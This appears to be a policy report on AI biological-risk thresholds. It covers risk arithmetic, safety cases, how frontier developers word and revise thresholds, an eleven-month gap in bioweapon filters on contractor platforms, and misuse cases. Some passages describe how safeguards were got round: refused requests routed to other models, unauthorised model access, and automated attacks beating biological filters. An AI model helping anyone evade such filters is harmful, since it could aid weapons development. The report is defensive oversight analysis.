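Claims about safeguards also have to account for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a developer calculates that its safeguards prevent 99.99% of 12,000 added deaths a year, leaving about one. If there is a 10% chance that the calculation is wrong and the safeguards don't work at all, the expected number is about 1,200 a year, which is over the limit. Improving the safeguards from 99.99% to 99.999% would make almost no difference. To meet the limit, the developer has to bring the chance of complete failure below about 8%.

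Using several independent arguments can reduce the chance that a safety case is wrong. The later safety analysis for the Geneva collider first argued that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, it argued, they would keep an electric charge, and existing evidence showed that charged ones weren't dangerous. If both claims were wrong, black holes dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed certain stars that still exist. An AI developer might similarly show that its filters stop attackers and that separate checks by DNA suppliers would stop those who got past the filters. If each argument has an independent 10% chance of failing, there is a 1% chance that both fail, which leaves about 120 expected deaths. If the same clever attacker could defeat both safeguards, the arguments aren't independent and the risk falls by less.

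Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculation, and that one team argue for safety while another tries to show danger. Another check is whether the method correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters. That works for cyberattacks, but hardly at all for epidemics.

Critics worry that the argument would forbid every action, since nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by arguing that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer works for Righetti's 1%, but we still need the formula to assess a developer's claimed 1 in a billion.

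### Numerical thresholds or reasoned safety arguments

Some critics think a field with estimates this poor shouldn't use numerical thresholds at all. Some experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues questioned whether any thresholds suit advanced AI, although no survey question addressed this directly.

One complaint is that such estimates are falsely precise. Righetti's estimate is 1.05% a year, with a range from 0.15% to nearly 13%. Uncertainty also grows with each guess in the calculation. The typical ranges from Righetti's reviewers spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. A limit on expected deaths therefore applies to the least certain number in the calculation.

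The other complaint is that numbers are easy to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want and give it "an added veneer of plausibility". In the example, a developer could cut the assumed rate of attempts tenfold for every group, and the rate for biology PhDs would still be within Righetti's range. The estimate of deaths added by the system would then fall from 12,000 to 1,200, and safeguards would have to prevent only 17% of them instead of 92%.

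The main alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators introduced the method in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it. The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, such as "This system does not make epidemics by lone attackers unacceptably likely", and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own reasons and evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that writing out the reasoning is a good way to test a judgment about risk, and that companies and regulators could use the method.

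A safety case can include evidence that doesn't translate well into a probability, such as the reasons a red-teamer gave for failing. It also lets developers use tests invented after the policy was written. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on arguments partly because the company can't yet specify in advance which tests it will use to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold.

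Stating a threshold in words instead of numbers does not reduce the uncertainty. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If the yearly risk doubled from 0.15% to 0.3%, readers could disagree about whether the increase was significant. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a policy whose only stated tolerance was "severe public safety risks", which an outsider cannot measure.

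Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong than a predicted "significant" rise, which could be consistent with almost any result. This argument is weaker for biology, where decades may pass without a result, but people can still dispute a number before anything happens. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* objects that critics have nothing to dispute when developers publish capability thresholds without justification. Readers can easily spot the tenfold cut in attempts in a published table. If a safety case instead said that "few people would attempt this", the claim would sound reasonable and be much harder to challenge.

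Written arguments can be manipulated too, because a company that writes its own safety case chooses which evidence to include. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's new risk reports still depend largely on self-reporting. Outside review would help with both numerical estimates and written arguments.

Safety engineers also criticize how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases are mostly attempts to justify a finished system just before release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, not merely because no plane crashed during tests. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the company has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different objection. He thinks safety cases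 are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk from the start of development.

The dispute is smaller than it appears, because someone has to choose a risk limit before a safety case can succeed or fail. Feakins and colleagues describe a risk assessment behind every good safety case, and one of its steps is to set an acceptable level of risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) want a democratic process to set that level. They object that AI companies and safety organisations have instead promoted risk tolerances distorted by a supposed arms race. If a safety case never states its limit, the choice is left to the company.

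Developers can also combine the two approaches. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template in which the main claim is that a system meets stated numerical thresholds. The developer says beforehand how it will combine the measurements, shows how uncertain the result is, and explains why it chose those thresholds. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest using a risk model's results as evidence in a safety case.

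For biological risk, the regulator should state the limit as a number, and the developer should argue in writing that its system stays within that limit, giving a range for every estimate. This makes the value judgment public without pretending the estimates are precise. For common cyberattacks, regulators can rely more on the estimates.

A developer that prefers a written argument also has to consider how likely that argument is to be wrong. Suppose its safety case needs ten independent claims to be true, and the developer is 99% sure of each. The chance that at least one is false is nearly 10%. If any false claim would make the safeguards fail completely, the system in the example adds about 1,150 expected deaths a year, which is over the limit.

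## Applying and revising biological thresholds

AI companies state their biological thresholds in words, not numbers, and judge whether each new system fits the description. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both treated systems as having crossed such a threshold, though neither company knew whether its systems had. A year later, Anthropic reworded another threshold as its systems approached it.

### How the companies word their thresholds

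The table compares the lower thresholds in Anthropic's policy of July 2026 (version 3.4), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
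| Weapon | Chemical or biological, with serious potential for catastrophe | Known chemical or biological threats | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, causing harm "at severe scale" |
| Comparison | The best AI models of 2023 (stated for its higher threshold) | Tools available in 2021 | No year in the definition |
| Evidence | A "strong argument" that the risk stays low | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests, then a safety case |

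A fixed comparison year prevents the "risk creep" described earlier, because the assessment of each new system includes all the help AI has added since that year. But the measured increase can depend on the year chosen. Suppose novices had a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 2% with the AI models of 2023 and 4% with a new system. Their chances have quadrupled since 2021, OpenAI's comparison year, and doubled since 2023, Anthropic's.

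Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. A system reaches OpenAI's threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without a person. It reaches Anthropic's if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

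These definitions may change again, because OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates to December 2023. Constantin reports that the reasons OpenAI gave concerned cyberattacks and an escaped model, not biology.

### Crossing a threshold as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for its lower threshold, which it calls ASL-3. Anthropic hadn't established that the system could help a novice build a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. Its policy at the time required those safeguards unless a system was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so this doubt was enough to require them. OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5 in August, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

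Both companies were in effect requiring proof of safety. That is reasonable when false alarms do little harm, and they do little to most users, who have no reason to ask about pathogens. Biologists are affected more because filters also block some of their legitimate questions.

A precautionary crossing leaves open whether the system is dangerous, and the company then has less reason to find out. In text dated February 2026, Anthropic's (2026) *Frontier Safety Roadmap* states as fact that its most powerful models can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. In the same month, Hong and colleagues reported that mid-2025 systems, including Opus 4, had made no significant difference to novices in a laboratory. Their trial was too small to rule out a doubling, and Anthropic had newer systems by then, so the two statements can both be true. But the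 threshold alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had learned something new or had just become used to its own precaution.

Anthropic's requirements for evidence have changed too. Its first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance, with a buffer to give warning well before a system reached the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed tests in October 2024, arguing that they could miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It dropped the exact buffer because nobody could confidently predict how large it should be. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a system was far enough from the threshold.

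In February 2026 Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards that future systems would need, and instead recommended that all developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It doesn't promise to follow this recommendation if others don't, because it thinks less careful rivals would then set the pace of AI development. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to admit what it won't do alone than to leave promises in place that it won't honour, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

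### Rewording the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has described its higher threshold in three ways:

| Date | What a system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Substantially improve weapons development by a moderately resourced state programme |
| February 2026 | "Significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to new weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |

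Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it wrote the latest version "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a good case for the change, because under the earlier wording a system that searches the scientific literature well could be said to help an expert significantly. The new version specifies the team, its budget and the expertise that the system has to replace. It also lowers the required damage from far beyond COVID-19 to the level of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross.

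In the other direction, the change makes the threshold much harder to cross. A system that let an expert team work ten times faster but couldn't replace its leading specialist might have met the February version but would not meet the May one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic concluded in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. It might therefore have reached a different conclusion under the February wording.

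The burden of proof also shifted. In 2025 Anthropic treated Opus 4 as crossing the lower threshold because it couldn't rule that out. In 2026 it was unsure about Mythos 5 and novel weapons, but still placed the system below the threshold. Such a system would be hard to describe as "sufficiently far away". In November Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold.

Anthropic justified the August decision partly by arguing that its models' poor strategic judgement made an attacker unlikely to get much from a single conversation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that an attacker may be missing only one piece of technical knowledge, which a single conversation could supply.

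Mowshowitz complains more broadly that companies will change a threshold whenever a system crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Setting a threshold in advance is meant to make the company act even if it finds reasons not to as a release approaches. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare write strict ones, but wants to require much stronger reasons, especially when a decision is pending.

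Anthropic can answer that it added protection anyway. It released Claude Fable 5 with filters covering a wide range of biological research because it could no longer be sure that its models wouldn't help a sophisticated user. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. But *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. Anthropic aimed to reduce false alarms and kept the restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology. The higher threshold constrained neither the tightening nor the later loosening of the filters, since Anthropic did both without deciding that any system had crossed it.

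A numerical limit would let outsiders check whether the May wording is looser than the previous wording. Anthropic has already published some of the necessary estimates. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimates that each capable group has a 1–10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per group per decade, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the range becomes 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, matching the lowest and highest overall figures Mowshowitz quotes.

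The illustrative limit used earlier would let AI add a 1 in 10 million annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. Anthropic's lowest figure for the risk is about 1 in 200,000 a year, so to stay within the limit, AI could account for no more than a fiftieth of it. Mowshowitz thinks even the highest figure is too low, partly because states have accidentally released pathogens before and groups are more likely to attempt an attack if they expect to succeed.

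### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, revealed that one of the company's main safeguards had been missing from part of its traffic. According to The Next Web, the filters that block help with biological weapons didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping, so no one was reviewing the traffic.

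Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as beneficial uses.

This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. By the rule of three, if 30 transcripts show no misuse, up to about 10% of the 378, or nearly 40, could still involve it. An attacker could have hidden most easily among the red-teamers, who are paid to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got such a job with one of its suppliers.

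The search also provides little evidence about how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti's highest central estimate, for capable biologists, is 0.3 attempts per million people a year. At that rate, 50,000 people would make about 0.015 attempts a year. Even at ten times that rate, there would be an 86% chance of no attempts in a given year.

Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It thought this gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger, partly because most conversations were short. It worried more that there might be similar gaps it didn't know about. Contractors had also obtained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which ran without biological filters for about two weeks while they had access.

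In the previous section's example, a 10% chance that the safeguards didn't work at all was enough to put a system over its limit. A developer that had estimated this chance at 5% might raise its estimate to 10% after discovering a gap in the safeguards. This would put its system over the limit even if nobody had used the gap.

### Five research projects and the number of attempts

A month later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases of biological research that worried the company:

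| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Filters blocked the requests that first drew attention. The platform supplying the researchers later sent refused requests to other companies' models |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| Studying how poxviruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
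| Cataloguing and optimising venom molecules | The work went largely unblocked |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | The work went largely unblocked, and the researcher asked for vague descriptions in progress reports |

The evidence doesn't show that researchers used AI models to develop biological weapons, although the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that they had. Anthropic wrote of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Research on how a virus becomes dangerous can help people make vaccines as well as weapons, and a scientist in a secret weapons programme may not know its purpose.

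An analyst's estimate of how many of the five projects were connected to weapons depends mostly on how common the analyst already thought such projects were. Suppose reviewers flag 90% of weapons projects and 5% of innocent ones. If 1 in 1,000 projects serves a weapons programme, a flagged project has about a 2% chance of doing so, and five flagged projects would include an average of 0.09 weapons projects. If 1 in 20 does, the chance is 49% and the average is 2.4. The lower starting figure may not be right for researchers linked to states. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

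The cases also can't be turned into a yearly rate, because Anthropic chose them for being unusual and can see only its own users. Anthropic separately checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Multiplying that number by twelve would count a long project again every month. The researchers Anthropic detects may also be the least careful, since a skilled attacker would try to make each request look harmless.

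Even if all five were weapons projects, they shouldn't change the number of attempts in Righetti's risk model, which covers lone attackers and very small groups. They are more relevant to the threshold for novel weapons, because they show that well-equipped teams doing potentially dangerous research want help from American AI systems and will work around restrictions to get it.

The cases provide better evidence about safeguards than about intentions. In the first, the platform's operator regained access within days of a ban and sent blocked requests elsewhere, a real example of the switching described earlier. The last three show the limits of filters that Anthropic designed to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that, in addition to filtering the most dangerous content, it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has checked.

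### When to make a new estimate

Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. That schedule can miss important changes. The contractor gap closed in April, but the public learned of it in August. The same report covered events only up to 15 July, so its coverage ended before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters. A developer should also make a new estimate when particular events occur:

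| Event | Part of the estimate to redo |
|---|---|
| The developer finishes a clearly more capable system | Success at each step |
| A trial gives a result outside the expected range | Success at the steps it covered |
| A safeguard fails, or the developer loosens it | Share of attacks that safeguards prevent |
| A rival releases a comparable system, or one with open weights | The baseline, and how many attackers would switch |
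| Investigators confirm an attempt, or precursors rise sharply | Number of attempts |
| The developer rewords the threshold | The whole estimate, under the old and new wording |

Such an update needs to tell the public what share of dangerous requests the filters still stop, which the 85% cut in blocked requests doesn't show. If Fable 5 had blocked 1,000 requests a day and only ten were dangerous, the cut would have let 850 more through. Those 850 could have included all ten dangerous requests or none of them.

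Someone outside the company should check the estimate. At Anthropic, staff draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a senior safety officer approve it. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from its public version. Crossing a biological threshold isn't enough to require that review. A trust that oversees the company can also request a review, but it hadn't done so for the August report.

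Outside review can change the conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk by automating research. METR saw unpublished material and still found that the report didn't adequately support the claim. A biological review would need experts with similar access and no financial interest in the company. They could publish the estimate, its range, the reasons for any change and a list of what they withheld, but keep secret any details that would help an attacker.

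Reviewers should also check whether the threshold still works. One sign that it doesn't is that every new system passes the test, as with the virology test. The developer should introduce a harder test before that happens and run both on the same systems, so that people can compare the results.

Repeated precautionary crossings are another sign that a threshold isn't working. One may be prudent, but if a company can't rule out danger for several systems in a row, its tests can't detect when the threshold is crossed. The company should keep the safeguards and either pay for a study that could settle the question or base the threshold on a capability that testers can recognise.

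When a company rewords a threshold that its next system might cross, it should judge that system under both versions and publish both results. If the system crosses only the old version, the company should apply the safeguards that version requires until an outside reviewer accepts the reason for the change. The company could still correct a bad threshold, but doing so would no longer immediately clear the system for release.

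The contractor gap lasted eleven months because Anthropic assumed that its filters were running. A simple check is to test every route people can use to reach a model with harmless requests that the filters should block. A weekly check on the contractor platforms would have revealed the problem within days.

A working filter also has to withstand people who try to get past it. By October 2026 Anthropic had built an automated system to attack its biological filters and compared it with outsiders competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days rather than the weeks or months of the competitions. A filter that had survived the human attempts was therefore weaker than it had seemed. Developers can now repeat such attacks every time they change a filter, and should lower their estimate of its protection when an attack succeeds.
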